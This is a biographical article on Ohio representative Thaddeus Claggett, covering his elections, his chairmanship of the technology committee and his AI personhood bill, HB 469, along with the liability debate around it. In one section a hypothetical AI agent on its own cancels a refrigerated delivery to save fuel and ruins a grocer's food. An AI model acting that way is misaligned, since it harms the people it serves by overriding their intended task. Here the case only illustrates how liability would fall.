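# Thaddeus Claggett: Ohio state representative and sponsor of an AI personhood bill

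## From a Newark construction firm to the Ohio House, up to 2022

Thaddeus (Thad) Claggett is a civil engineer and construction executive from Newark, Ohio, who has served in the Ohio House of Representatives as a Republican since January 2023. Any reputation he has outside the state comes from House Bill 469 (HB 469), which he introduced in 2025. LegiList's *Thaddeus J. Claggett*, an index of his bills, lists it as a measure to declare AI systems nonsentient and prohibit legal personhood. Sentience is the capacity to feel or to have experiences. Legal personhood is the status that lets an entity hold legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or the duty to answer a lawsuit. Humans have it, and corporations have it in part, though hardly anyone thinks a corporation feels anything.

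Ohio's legislature, the General Assembly, consists of the House and the Senate. Each of the House's 99 members represents one district for a two-year term, so every seat is up for election every other November. Voters choose each party's candidate in a primary some months earlier. Where one party reliably wins in November, the primary effectively decides who gets the seat, and Claggett has only run in reliably Republican areas. When a member quits mid-term, that member's party colleagues in the House pick the replacement, who then faces the next primary as an incumbent without having won an election for the seat.

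### The firm, the trade associations and the library

Claggett studied civil engineering and business administration at Ohio Northern University and earned a bachelor's degree in 1994, according to Ballotpedia's *Thaddeus Claggett*. He later earned a master's degree in theology. The Ohio House of Representatives' *Thaddeus J. Claggett Biography*, written during his first term, describes the master's as recently completed but doesn't name the institution or give a date. He mentioned his master's program in June 2022, so he did at least some of the work for it before his election.

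Claggett is president of Claggett & Sons, a commercial and industrial contractor in Newark. His grandfather, Lloyd Claggett, founded the company in 1953, according to Associated Builders and Contractors' *Prominent ABC Member Thad Claggett Announces a Run for Ohio Statehouse*. Claggett and his biographers all call it a fourth-generation business, although a founder's grandson would be the third generation. The count presumably includes an ancestor who was building before the company existed. His first job, he told Ballotpedia, was picking up nails and cleaning construction sites, and he moved into the office some time after college. He kept his job at the firm after entering politics, and Claggett (2025) still named it as his employer in his *2024 Financial Disclosure Statement*.

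Claggett's construction business led him into two lobbying groups. He chaired both the Central Ohio chapter and the statewide body, ABC of Ohio, of Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a national trade association of mostly non-union construction firms. He was also a director of an area action council for the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), which lobbies for small companies. ABC is open about wanting its members in office, and its announcement of his first campaign quoted the association's motto, "Get Into Politics or Get Out of Business."

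His longest public service was at the Licking County Library, where he was president of the board of trustees throughout 2022, the year of his second campaign. At a meeting that December, he looked back on seventeen years as a trustee, according to the minutes of the *Special Board Meeting* (2022), which puts his start around 2005. The board oversaw a general fund of about $6.65 million in November 2022. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 3375.22*, as it stood then, judges of the county's court of common pleas appointed three of the seven trustees and the county commissioners appointed the other four, all to unpaid seven-year terms. By the board's next regular meeting, in January 2023, another trustee had become president and Claggett was no longer on the roll.

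That seems to be as close as he came to local office, and the Ohio House was apparently the first elected public office he held. Ballotpedia's list of his candidacies begins with the 2020 House race. Neither his official biography nor a 2024 profile by The Reporting Project, a news site run by Denison University's journalism program, mentions a seat on a city council, school board or township board. Ballotpedia does not cover every small local election, so this is not quite proof, but he ran on his record of service and would have had good reason to mention such a seat.

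### The 2020 primary

In November 2019, Scott Ryan, who represented Newark in what was then District 71, resigned to run Ohio Third Frontier, a state program that supports technology startups. House Republicans gave the seat to Mark Fraizer, a Newark City Council member who managed information technology projects at Huntington National Bank (Ohio Manufacturers' Association, 2019). Claggett challenged him at the first opportunity.

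ABC of Ohio endorsed Claggett, while the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's political action committee endorsed Fraizer. The Republican nominee was likely to win the seat, since the party's candidate had taken more than 60 percent of the vote in every general election in the district since 2012.

The primary was scheduled for March 17, 2020. The day before, the state's health director ordered the polls closed because of COVID-19, and the legislature then extended the primary to April 28, with nearly all of the voting by mail. Bricker Graydon's *2020 Ohio Primary Election* (2020), a law firm's summary of the results, showed Fraizer leading by so little that the official count might have to decide the race. All for Ohio's *2020 Primary Election Report* (2020) put the gap at under 300 votes, with mailed ballots still eligible to arrive until May 8. Claggett lost the final count by 307 votes, 5,681 to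 5,374, and Fraizer beat the Democrat, Mark Carr, in November with 62.8 percent of the vote.

### How District 71 became District 68

Claggett's second run was for a seat with a different number, and the election fell on an unplanned date, both because of a dispute over district maps.

Ohio's redistricting commission redraws the state's legislative districts after each census to even out their populations. On February 7, 2022, the Ohio Supreme Court threw out the commission's second map as a partisan gerrymander, a map drawn to favor one party. The commission adopted a third map on February 24, and the court struck it down on March 16, according to Loyola Law School's *Gonidakis v. Ohio Redistricting Comm'n*. Ohio then had no lawful legislative districts, so it took the legislative races off its May 3 primary ballot.

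A group of Republican voters had meanwhile asked a federal court to step in. On April 20 a three-judge panel gave the state until May 28 to find its own solution and named the rejected third map as the fallback. The commission then adopted the third map again, and the Ohio Supreme Court rejected it again. On May 27 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, in *Gonidakis v. LaRose* (2022), ordered the state to use that map "for this year's elections only" and to hold the legislative primaries on August 2.

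The panel split two to one. Judge Benjamin Beaton, in the majority, called the remedy "the least bad option available." Chief Judge Algenon Marbley, dissenting, thought the majority had caused the result by announcing the fallback in April, which let the commission know it only had to wait. He had a point, since the commission never tried to draw a new plan after the April ruling. But the map stood for 2022, and Claggett won his seat under lines that the state's highest court had twice held unconstitutional. Nothing suggests that he helped draw them.

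On the new map, Newark fell in District 68, which covers central and western Licking County. The old District 68 covered eastern Delaware County and Knox County. House Republicans appointed Shawn Stevens to that seat in March 2022 after Rick Carfagna resigned, and The Delaware Gazette reported his swearing-in. Stevens ran in the new District 61 that August and lost. He was the last person to represent a District 68 before Claggett, and Ballotpedia names him as Claggett's predecessor. The district number is correct, but the listing is misleading because Stevens's district did not include Newark, and Claggett displaced Fraizer and never ran against Stevens.

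### The 2022 rematch

In a candidate survey he submitted to Ballotpedia in June 2022, Claggett, then 51, explained why he was running. He wrote that he did not "NEED this statehouse 'job,'" but he thought the sitting representative, "appointed for political expediency," was not qualified to help the county, and he felt compelled to do more than criticize. Fraizer had entered the House by appointment, but he had since beaten Claggett in a primary and won a general election.

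Claggett gave three main messages in the survey. One was constitutional conservatism, with freedom as the key element "even in a fallen world." Another was compassion for people in difficulty, though he cautioned that local government and private organizations do some things better than the state. The third was about the chipmaker Intel, which had announced earlier that year that it would build a factory in Licking County. Claggett wrote of the "good / ill" that the news had brought and presented himself as a civil engineer who "actually understands how to plan for this type of event."

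His claim was reasonable, since a commercial builder knows about sites, drainage, roads and permits, and a bank's IT project manager probably knows less about them. It is less clear how much that knowledge would help a state legislator, because local governments, which he wanted the state to leave room for, handle much of the planning around a large factory, especially zoning. When asked which policy areas he cared about, he listed constitutional freedoms, jobs and business, and spending and taxes. He did not mention artificial intelligence in any of his answers.

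The Ohio Republican Party endorsed Fraizer. Claggett had the support of Americans for Prosperity (AFP), a national free-market advocacy group whose Ohio branch was backing nine state candidates that summer. AFP attacked Fraizer for cosponsoring House Bill 235. Kolas (2022), who opposed the bill, wrote in *House Bill 235 makes hiring, doing business in Ohio more expensive* that it would have required Ohio's oil refineries to draw 80 percent of their contracted construction workers from apprenticeship programs by 2024. A foundation representing the construction trades testified for the bill.

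AFP told voters that the bill would raise energy prices. That inference was contestable. The bill regulated who could work on refineries, and the argument was that higher labor costs would raise gas prices. ABC of Ohio and NFIB-Ohio, the two lobbies Claggett had served, also opposed the bill, and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Vote No on HB 235* (2022) listed them alongside AFP.

Claggett won on August 2 by 4,034 votes to 2,924, or 58 percent to 42. Beth Lear, the ABC of Ohio executive who had testified against House Bill 235, beat Stevens in District 61 the same night. The Ohio Society of CPAs' *Low turnout and incumbent upsets mark Ohio's Aug. 2 primary* (2022) described both results as wins by challengers with construction industry backgrounds over incumbents endorsed by the state party.

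Americans for Prosperity (2022) called the race its Ohio branch's first successful campaign against a sitting incumbent. The group's share of the credit is hard to determine, because the tens of thousands of doors knocked and more than half a million pieces of mail it reported covered all its Ohio races, with no figure for District 68. Backing the refinery bill can't have been enough on its own to defeat the incumbent. The Ohio Legislature's *House Bill 235 Documents* list 19 other Republicans as sponsors or cosponsors, and all of them appear among the party's nominees in Bricker Graydon's *2022 August Primary Election Results and Analysis* (2022). Claggett also didn't need an outside group to make him competitive, since he had come within 307 votes of winning two years earlier.

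The vote totals themselves are suggestive:

| Republican primary | Claggett | Fraizer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020, District 71 | 5,374 | 5,681 | 11,055 |
| August 2022, District 68 | 4,034 | 2,924 | 6,958 |

Claggett won with 1,340 fewer votes than he had received when he lost, while Fraizer's total fell by almost half. The boundaries had changed, so the two electorates were not quite the same, but the stand-alone August primary probably kept many people at home, and Claggett's supporters were more determined to vote. Statewide, only about 632,000 people voted, or 7.9 percent. The election cost $25 million to run, or $39 a vote according to WOSU's *Ohio's forgotten primary and lessons from the Kansas abortion vote*.

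Ballotpedia reports that Claggett raised $139,335 for the race he lost and $18,920 for the 2022 cycle, so his own fundraising does not explain the turnaround. Those figures cover only the disclosures available to Ballotpedia and may leave out outside groups' spending on his behalf, so AFP's mailings could well have made up part of the difference.

No Democrat had filed for the seat. District 68 was one of 20 districts where Bricker Graydon's list of November matchups showed a Republican and no Democratic opponent. Claggett's only challenger in the general election was Daniel Crawford, an independent write-in candidate. On November 8, 2022, Claggett received 30,205 votes, 98.1 percent of the total, and Crawford received 595. Claggett's term began on January 1, 2023.

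## First term and the technology committee, 2023 to September 2025

Speaker Jason Stephens made Claggett vice chair of the House Technology Innovation Committee in January 2023, less than a month into his first term. Claggett cited his career as his qualification, saying "I've worked in engineering for a very long time" in the Ohio House of Representatives' press release *Claggett Appointed Vice Chair of Ohio House Technology Innovation Committee* (2023). Stephens predicted that Claggett would bring a "new perspective," especially on the modernization of industries, but neither man mentioned artificial intelligence.

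A vice chair runs meetings when the chair is away and has little other power. Civil engineering has little to do with software, but it was relevant to the technology project that mattered most to Claggett's constituents because that project was a building site.

### Intel's plant and growth in Licking County

Intel is building two chip factories in the Licking County part of New Albany. It puts the investment at $28 billion and calls it the largest by a private company in Ohio's history. It expects the first phase to create 3,000 jobs at Intel and 7,000 in construction. The cost has risen since the announcement, and Axios' *Intel's Ohio One project delayed until at least 2030* (2025) still used the older figure of $20 billion.

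When Intel announced the project in 2022, it expected to deliver the first chips in 2025. In February 2025, Intel's *Ohio One Construction Timeline Update* moved the completion of the first fab to 2030, with production to begin in 2030 or 2031. The second fab would be completed in 2031 and begin operating in 2032. Axios counted this as the project's second major delay.

Those dates still stood in late 2026. *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (Vugrincic, 2026) reported in August that the plant would open by 2031 and that Intel was still adjusting the schedule to customer demand. EconoTimes' *Steelwork Advances at Intel's Ohio Site as Fab Operations Target 2030–31* described workers installing a major structural truss that fall. The plant in Claggett's district has been under construction throughout his time in the House and has not yet produced any chips.

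Discussing the project during his 2024 campaign, he told The Reporting Project, "Growth is good, but we have to manage that growth." He did not want growth to make residents' lives harder, and he thought managing it meant handling "the processing and zoning of said growth." Few people in Licking County would have disagreed, and he gave little detail about what the state, rather than local government, should do.

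### Re-election in 2024

Claggett's top issue in 2024 was growth. He ran unopposed in the March Republican primary, and the general election was his first against an opponent whose name was on the ballot. The Democrat, Michael E. Smith, was a union bricklayer who campaigned on wages, safe working conditions and workers' rights. Claggett also came from the construction industry, where he had led the state association of mostly non-union builders.

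Claggett won by 35,448 votes to 24,775, or 58.9 percent to 41.1. The race was inexpensive, and he raised $25,655 and spent $8,824, according to Ballotpedia. Griffin and Glass, who covered the result for The Reporting Project, found that his donations included $1,000 from Associated Builders and Contractors, $2,000 from a realtors' political action committee and $5,000 from the campaign fund Friends of Tiberi. They found no financial reports for Smith.

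The rest of his platform was conventional for an Ohio Republican. He strongly opposed abortion, and the day after voters added abortion rights to the state constitution in November 2023, he and 26 other House members signed a letter promising to defend the state's existing laws. He supported a bill against discrimination toward people who refuse a vaccine for reasons of conscience. The Reporting Project highlighted two laws he had cosponsored in his first term, one that excuses breastfeeding mothers from jury duty and another that raises the penalties for fleeing the police. Its profile of him doesn't mention AI or any technology apart from Intel's plant.

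### What the chair controls

The House chose a new Speaker, Matt Huffman, for the 136th General Assembly, which covers 2025 and 2026. Huffman promoted Claggett to chair of the committee, now called Technology and Innovation. In the Ohio House of Representatives' *Claggett Appointed as Chair of Technology, Innovation Committee* (2025), dated January 15, Claggett said the committee's job was to "foster innovation while also protecting constitutional liberties." He didn't say which liberties he thought technology threatened. He also called Ohio, and Licking County in particular, "the technological center of the Midwest." That was premature with respect to Intel, which six weeks later postponed the opening of its plant there to the next decade.

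Claggett also sits on the committees for Commerce and Labor, Government Oversight, and Public Insurance and Pensions, according to the July roster from the Ohio House of Representatives (2025). The January announcement is less reliable on this point because it lists the last committee as "Personal Insurance and Pensions" and, in the same sentence, gives Claggett's name as "Click," the surname of another member.

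The chairmanship matters more than the other seats because a chair decides which bills the committee hears and when. A bill normally needs several hearings. Its sponsors speak at the first, and supporters, opponents and "interested parties," who take neither side, speak at later ones. The committee can then vote to report the bill, which means sending it on with a recommendation. A bill the chair leaves off the agenda usually goes no further.

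The Ohio House of Representatives' *Announcement of Committee Meeting* (2025) for October 14, which lists Claggett as chair, illustrates how closely a chair can control the handling of each bill. Of the four bills on the agenda, one was scheduled to be heard from its sponsors, one from its supporters, and one from opponents and interested parties. Only the fourth, House Bill 159, was listed for a possible vote.

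House Bill 159 would create grants to help manufacturers adopt new technology. Its sponsors introduced it on March 6, 2025. Claggett's committee received it on March 19 but did not hold a first hearing until May 6. The committee approved an amended version on October 14. The Rules and Reference Committee sent the bill to the Finance Committee the next day, according to the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 159 Status*.

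As chair, Claggett could advance a bill or hold it back, but he could not choose which bills his committee received or guarantee them a vote of the full House. Huffman, who appoints the chairs, also leads Rules and Reference, the committee that assigns bills to the others.

### What the committee heard

The Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation Committee Meeting* (2025) pages list the agenda and witnesses for each hearing. The attached minutes indicate that the committee met twelve times from February 25 to September 30, with a break from mid-June until the last of these meetings. It heard at least eleven bills in that time. The table also shows which of these bills Claggett cosponsored, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *Thaddeus J. Claggett Legislation*.

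| Bill | Subject | First hearing in 2025 | Claggett a cosponsor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 18 | State cryptocurrency reserve | February 25 | No |
| HB 78 | Digital driver's licenses | February 25 | No |
| HB 84 | Innocence Act | March 11 | Yes |
| HB 116 | Blockchain Basics Act | March 11 | Yes |
| HB 159 | Manufacturing technology grants | May 6 | No |
| HB 202 | Legislative oversight of state IT | May 6 | No |
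| HB 185 | Use of a person's likeness; deepfakes | May 20 | No |
| HB 283 | Cybersecurity programs for local government | June 3 | No |
| HB 301 | Digital Fair Repair Act | June 10 | No |
| HB 317 | Ban on buying certain foreign drones | September 30 | No |
| HB 349 | Call centers and consumer protection | September 30 | No |

AI first appeared by name on May 20, when Amy Glasscock gave the members a presentation on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The Ohio House of Representatives lists the first hearing of House Bill 185 for the same morning. Representatives Adam Mathews and Ty Mathews wrote the bill to restrict unauthorized use of a person's "persona" and to ban certain deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings of real people, usually made with AI. The term "persona" is unrelated to legal personhood, and the bill does not change the legal status of AI systems.

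On June 10, Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, supported the deepfake bill, as did the state's broadcasters and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The Motion Picture Association opposed it at the third hearing, on September 30, according to the Ohio House of Representatives. Claggett had not signed on to the bill, but that doesn't mean he opposed it, because members often sign on late, as he did with the blockchain bill.

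Claggett's position on House Bill 116, the blockchain bill, is better documented. A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that underlies cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. The bill had its second hearing on March 25, and all the witnesses listed by the Ohio House of Representatives supported it. One came from the Ohio branch of Americans for Prosperity, which had backed Claggett against Fraizer in 2022. After a fifth hearing on June 17, the committee recommended that the House pass a revised version. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025) for June 18 shows that Claggett and the committee's twelve other members, including four Democrats, signed the report. The same entry adds him as a cosponsor. The bill later passed the House.

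The committee held far more hearings on blockchain and cryptocurrency than on AI. By the end of September, House Bills 18 and 116 had had eight hearings between them, while the deepfake bill had had three. The difference is weak evidence of the chair's priorities, because the deepfake bill started ten weeks later and was then interrupted by the summer break.

Claggett also cosponsored the Innocence Act. The Ohio House of Representatives listed Yost, the Catholic Conference of Ohio, the Center for Christian Virtue and a trade association for online age-verification companies among its supporters at a March 18 hearing. Outside the bills his committee heard, Claggett put his name to House Bill 176, which would set up a "regulatory sandbox," a program that lets businesses test new products with some state rules relaxed. These bills fit his January statement reasonably well. Two favor new industries,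 and the Innocence Act suggests he was also willing to regulate technology. They offer little evidence of what he thought of AI.

### His own bills before HB 469

The bills Claggett wrote himself in 2025 were on two other subjects that a contractor would know well. House Bill 49 would allow the creation of water improvement districts. House Bill 69 deals with tax deductions for depreciation and "enhanced expensing." Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine or building over the years of its use, while expensing lets a business deduct the cost at once.

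Claggett appears to have filed both bills within about two months of the session's start. The House numbers bills roughly in the order members introduce them, and both have lower numbers than House Bill 78, which had its first hearing on February 25. The House still lists both in the version he introduced, so neither has passed.

House Bill 49 could be the growth management legislation he had talked about in his campaign, since new housing and factories need water, but its title isn't enough to confirm this. A third bill, House Bill 460, would let certain officials carry handguns in government buildings. Judging by its number, it was introduced shortly before HB 469. So when Claggett introduced the AI bill on September 23, 2025, he had chaired the technology committee for eight months and had sponsored no other technology bill that session.

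### When AI became his concern

The public record does not show when or why Claggett took up AI. He didn't mention it on becoming vice chair in 2023 or chair in 2025, and it does not appear in the 2024 profile. The presentation on generative AI came four months before he filed HB 469, and the deepfake hearings took place before and after the filing. Either could have influenced him, as could something he read on his own. The hearing pages list the witnesses and their documents but not the members' questions, and none of his statements connect the bill to anything the committee heard.

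Claggett did not explain afterward how he came to the bill's subject. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) quoted him at length in November 2025 on the bill's purpose but did not cover that question.

Claggett filed House Bill 469 a week before his committee met for the first time since June. The Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Status* shows that the bill went to Technology and Innovation on October 1, so Claggett was in charge of scheduling the hearings on his own bill.

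## House Bill 469 and Claggett's case for it, September to November 2025

HB 469 would add Chapter 1357 to the Ohio Revised Code. The first five of its twelve sections deal mostly with the legal status of AI systems. The other seven deal with safety and with who is responsible when an AI system does harm.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI very broadly, as any software, machine or system that can simulate "humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving," and that works by data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic "or other computational methods." Every program uses some computational method, so only the requirement to simulate humanlike functions narrows the definition. The bill defines a "person" as a human being or any entity that Ohio law recognizes as a legal person, but never an AI system.

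Section 1357.02 declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and denies them every form of legal personhood. It also prohibits considering them to have consciousness, self-awareness "or similar traits of living beings." Presumably this prohibition binds courts and state agencies, since the bill sets no penalty for people who believe AI systems have these traits.

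The next three sections would bar an AI system from being the spouse or domestic partner of a human or another AI system, from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, and from owning property. Any such marriage or appointment would be void. Any assets an AI system generates or manages would go to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation." Three different companies could fill those roles, and the bill has no rule for choosing between them.

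House Bill 469 would require developers, manufacturers and owners to "prioritize" safety mechanisms, and owners to supervise any system that could affect human welfare, property or public safety. After a death, a significant injury or major property damage, owners or developers would have to notify "the relevant authorities." The bill does not name those authorities or set any fines. House Bill 524, which targets AI that encourages self-harm, came before Claggett's committee that November. It is much more specific and would let the attorney general seek up to $50,000 per violation, according to The Blade's *Lawmakers seek to ban AI models that encourage physical harm* (2025).

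HB 469 would work mainly through private lawsuits. Meeker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expected no direct cost to the state and thought the bill might make cases about AI harm easier for courts to decide.

### An example: the agent that cancels a delivery

Suppose an Ohio trucking company buys an AI agent, a program that can take actions on its own, to manage deliveries. The agent cancels a refrigerated delivery to save fuel, and a grocer loses $80,000 worth of food.

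The grocer could not sue the agent, because section 1357.08 voids any attempt to hold an AI system liable. The trucking company would be responsible for the loss. Section 1357.06 makes "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm, whether someone used the system as intended or misused it. The company counts as an owner because it deployed the agent. It would be responsible even if none of its employees chose to cancel the run. The company would also not be excused simply because the developer had sold the agent as "aligned," meaning that it reliably does what people intend. If nobody was supervising the agent overnight, the grocer could argue negligence as well.

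The dispatcher who started the agent might also be liable as a "user." The bill does not define that term or explain how an owner and a user would divide the damages.

The developer would pay if a defect in the agent's design, construction or instructions was the proximate cause of the loss, a cause close enough to the loss for the law to count it. An agent that ignored a setting to protect perishable loads might count as defective. If the trucking company had switched that setting off against the instructions, this would look like misuse, and the developer would not be liable unless the grocer proved negligence or a design defect. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), written for the legislature's research office, divides liability between owners, users and developers in the same way.

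But the bill's definition of "owner" includes anyone who "creates" or "operates" an AI system, so a developer is arguably an owner too. The grocer could then try to hold the developer to the stricter rule for owners, without having to prove a defect. The words "directed or employed" might protect a developer that had sold the agent and had no further involvement with it, but they would give less protection to one that still ran the agent on its own servers.

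FindLaw, a legal information site, wrote that the liability provisions would not appear to change existing law. That is probably right about the trucking company, which had promised a delivery and would owe the grocer for breaking the promise whatever software it used. It is harder to accept for section 1357.06 in general, because someone hurt by a stranger's software would often have to prove carelessness under current law, and the section's rule for owners contains no such requirement. A court might read one into it, because the separate section on negligent supervision would otherwise add little.

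### Claggett's argument

Claggett was the only witness at the bill's first hearing, on October 21, according to the Ohio House's *Technology and Innovation* page for the bill. He also explained his reasons to reporters that fall. His argument begins with the courts.

Claggett told Evans that Western law judges an individual's responsibility before a court. Developers are now building systems that imitate individuals, and he thought the courts were "not yet set up for the intrusion of fake systems that portray human activity." A defendant could blame the system and deny having done anything. Claggett wanted courts to find that a human had done wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind."

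Claggett also wanted the rule in place before AI became part of everyday life. He told Fox News that AI had tremendous potential as a tool but also to cause harm, and that the state needed a legal framework before "bad actors start exploiting legal loopholes." He wanted Ohio law to leave no question about AI's status, "no matter how sophisticated" it became. He made a similar case against federal efforts to stop states from regulating AI. In the Ohio House of Representatives' *Ohio legislators slam latest federal threat to curtail state AI laws*, he predicted that people would use AI against Ohioans and wanted rules "to prepare our courts."

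None of these statements cites a case in which someone escaped liability by blaming an AI system. This weakens the argument for the bill but doesn't defeat it, since the bill is meant to prevent such cases. Whether preventing them requires a new law depends on whether an Ohio court would accept that excuse today, and Claggett gave no reason to think one would.

Claggett considers the line permanent for theological reasons. He has a master's degree in theology, and he told Evans that a synthetic intelligence, however well developed, is fundamentally different from human beings, who are made "imago dei," in the image of God. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay by Tony Rost, reports that Claggett gave the same answer when asked how he could be confident that AI would never develop inner experience. On this view, moral agency comes from bearing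 God's image, so a machine can't acquire it by getting better at imitation.

"It makes no difference the ability of a donkey to speak," he told Evans, since speech would not make it human. He was probably thinking of Balaam's donkey in the Book of Numbers, which speaks to complain about being beaten.

Most of the publicity focused on the marriage ban. *Wedding Rift*, Landymore's article for the technology site Futurism, led with it, and Stephen Colbert joked on *The Late Show* that Claggett opposed technology because his name was 200 years old. Claggett took the jokes well and called the marriage ban "amusing." He also cited, as an example, a social media post about a Japanese woman who had just married her AI boyfriend.

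According to Fox News, his serious concern was that an AI system could acquire a spouse's legal powers, such as making medical or financial decisions or holding power of attorney. The marriage ban is a roundabout way to prevent this, because people can give power of attorney to someone they aren't married to, and the bill never mentions power of attorney by name. The general ban on legal personhood would do more to prevent it, and would also rule out AI marriages without a separate section.

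### Whether the bill needs to call AI nonsentient

Claggett's argument about the courts supports holding humans responsible for harm done with AI and barring AI systems from legal personhood. Ohio could adopt both rules without deciding whether AI feels anything.

*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that states have wide discretion over which entities they treat as legal persons. Legal personhood does not depend on sentience, since corporations have it and donkeys, which can feel pain, do not. Claggett's example of a talking donkey therefore counts against section 1357.02. He is right that the donkey would not be human, but nobody has to declare donkeys nonsentient to reach that result.

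In *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future* (2025), Heather Alexander, a human rights lawyer, and Jonathan Simon, a philosopher, made nearly the same point. They agreed with Claggett about the donkey, and they agreed that people should not be able to marry chatbots. They also thought that today's AI systems were unlikely to be conscious. But they objected that the law keeps people from marrying animals without denying that animals have feelings, which is a question of fact. They contrasted HB 469, under which no test result could ever count, with the model law on brain death, which relies on scientific indicators that experts review and update.

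The declaration has one possible use. Judge Katherine Forrest, in an essay discussed in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, suggested that evidence of sentience might force courts to consider giving AI rights like those of humans or protections like those of animals. A legislature that wanted to prevent this could declare in advance that AI isn't sentient. The ban on personhood already blocks most of the rights, but the declaration adds a barrier to animal-like protections, which don't depend on being a person. Claggett may want that barrier, but his arguments about courts and liability don't support it.

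A friendlier reading is that the declaration is a legal fiction, something the law treats as true for its own purposes whatever the facts are. The phrase "for all purposes under the laws of this state" fits that reading, but Claggett's explanation doesn't. He told Evans that the bill was trying to define "what will forever and always be non-sentient." A statute can't determine whether a machine is sentient, though it can require Ohio's courts to ignore evidence of sentience.

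Even if someone accepts the imago dei, it doesn't follow that only humans, or only living things, can have experiences. The doctrine sets humans apart from animals too, and animals feel pain. It can support the view that only humans are morally responsible, which is what Claggett needs for his liability rules.

Rost wrote in The Regulatory Review that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. He also cited a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The survey measures opinion, and researchers who build AI are not necessarily experts on consciousness, but its estimates are a poor basis for saying "forever and always."

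Rost proposed a clause that would make such laws expire unless the legislature renewed them, or one that would force a review if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had changed. He overstated the problem when he wrote that these laws close the question permanently, because a later legislature can repeal them. But HB 469 contains neither clause, and adding one would not weaken Claggett's position on liability.

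### The November hearings

Supporters testified on November 4. Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said the bill would close a dangerous loophole. Without it, he argued, a corporation could deploy an AI system, let it cause financial or physical harm, and then disclaim responsibility for what its "AI agent" had done. He also defended the marriage ban, saying it would keep an AI tool from making financial or medical decisions for a human spouse.

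The other supporter was John Crisp, founder of the Toledo company FalconForge AI. He told the committee that every algorithm has a human author, a human deployer and a human beneficiary, and that those parties must answer for it. He also asked for mandatory audit trails, which the bill lacked, so that a court could see "which human made which decision, at what time," The Blade reported. The proposal was useful because HB 469 makes the owner or user responsible but does not require anyone to keep the records an injured person would need to show what happened.

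The November 13 hearing was more critical. The House page lists David Edmonson of TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI companies, as an opponent. Cory Scott, head of the Center for Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection at Cleveland State University, and Stephanie Stock of Ohio Advocates for Medical Freedom appeared as interested parties.

TechNet and Scott agreed that the definition of AI was too broad. TechNet warned that it could take in "any data-driven or rules-based software," and Scott gave spellcheck and GPS navigation as examples. Claggett accepted this criticism. He told Evans that amendments were coming and that he planned to work on the definition in particular, "to tighten up that language on what we mean, what we don't mean." He was right to accept it, because under the broad definition a driver using GPS would be operating an AI system and might be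 required to give it "proper oversight."

After the hearing, Alexander and Simon took the same complaint further, asking whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still legally marry. They granted that the drafters surely didn't intend to prevent such a marriage. The concern seems far-fetched, because the bill denies personhood to AI systems, and a human being with an implant would still be a natural person.

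The critics disagreed about liability. TechNet called the bill's provisions "an existential risk" for developers and argued that product liability law already covered negligent or defective design. Scott thought that product liability law generally did not reach software, because software is not tangible personal property. The bill's clause on defects mostly repeats existing law if TechNet was right, but if Scott was right, it could open developers to a kind of lawsuit they do not now face, which is a greater risk than TechNet's own account of the law suggested.

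Scott did not oppose extending liability to software, but he warned that it would be a "significant burden" for any software company and could be prohibitive for open-source developers, who publish their code for anyone to use. He asked for an exemption for those developers.

Claggett responded to worries about developers by telling Evans that if a company's software was correct, "we're not gonna blame them for somebody misusing their software." The bill partly supports this, because misuse by an owner or user does not by itself make the developer liable. But TechNet and Scott were worried about liability for defects, which complex software almost always has. Claggett's assurance also depends on courts distinguishing developers from owners, which the bill's definition of "owner" makes difficult, though he could fix that with a small amendment.

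Scott also found the duty to prioritize safety too abstract and preferred to make companies disclose how they had modeled risk during development. He recommended borrowing from the GUARD Act, a U.S. Senate bill that would require chatbots to state regularly that they are not human. This proposal addressed Claggett's fear of machines that pass for people more directly than any other at the hearings.

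Scott's last suggestion was to replace "sentience" with "consciousness." He reasoned that animals are sentient but nobody would trust them with important decisions, whereas consciousness implies autonomy, reflective thought and self-awareness. The change would bring the bill's language closer to its purpose, which is to keep AI from making decisions that belong to people. The underlying problem would remain, because the legislature would still be ruling on a question of fact. HB 469 also already denies that AI systems have consciousness, in the sentence after it declares them nonsentient. Evans reported no specific reply from Claggett on this point, on risk disclosures or on open-source software.

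Outside the committee, the Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* argued that the bill would drive investment to states with lighter rules, such as Utah. But Utah had already banned AI personhood in 2024, so such a ban evidently does not keep a state off the group's list. The group's objection is stronger against HB 469's liability rules and its ban on AI ownership of digital assets.

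### The Missouri bill

Much of HB 469 resembles an earlier Missouri bill, *House Bill No. 1462*, which a legislator named Amato introduced in February 2025, seven months before Claggett introduced his. The two bills cover the same subjects in almost the same order, and several passages match nearly word for word. The Missouri bill died in May, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

| Provision | Missouri HB 1462 | Ohio HB 469 |
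|---|---|---|
| Title | "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" | No short title |
| Types of AI named in the definition | "AGI, ASI, or GAI" | The same types, spelled out |
| Marriage and company office | Void | Void, in nearly identical wording |
| "Emergent properties" | Defined but never used | Defined but never used |
| Blaming the AI system | Void to shift blame "solely" onto it | Void to hold it liable |
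| Parent companies | Courts may reach them on any of three grounds if the harm is significant | Not liable unless the claimant proves one of nearly the same three grounds |

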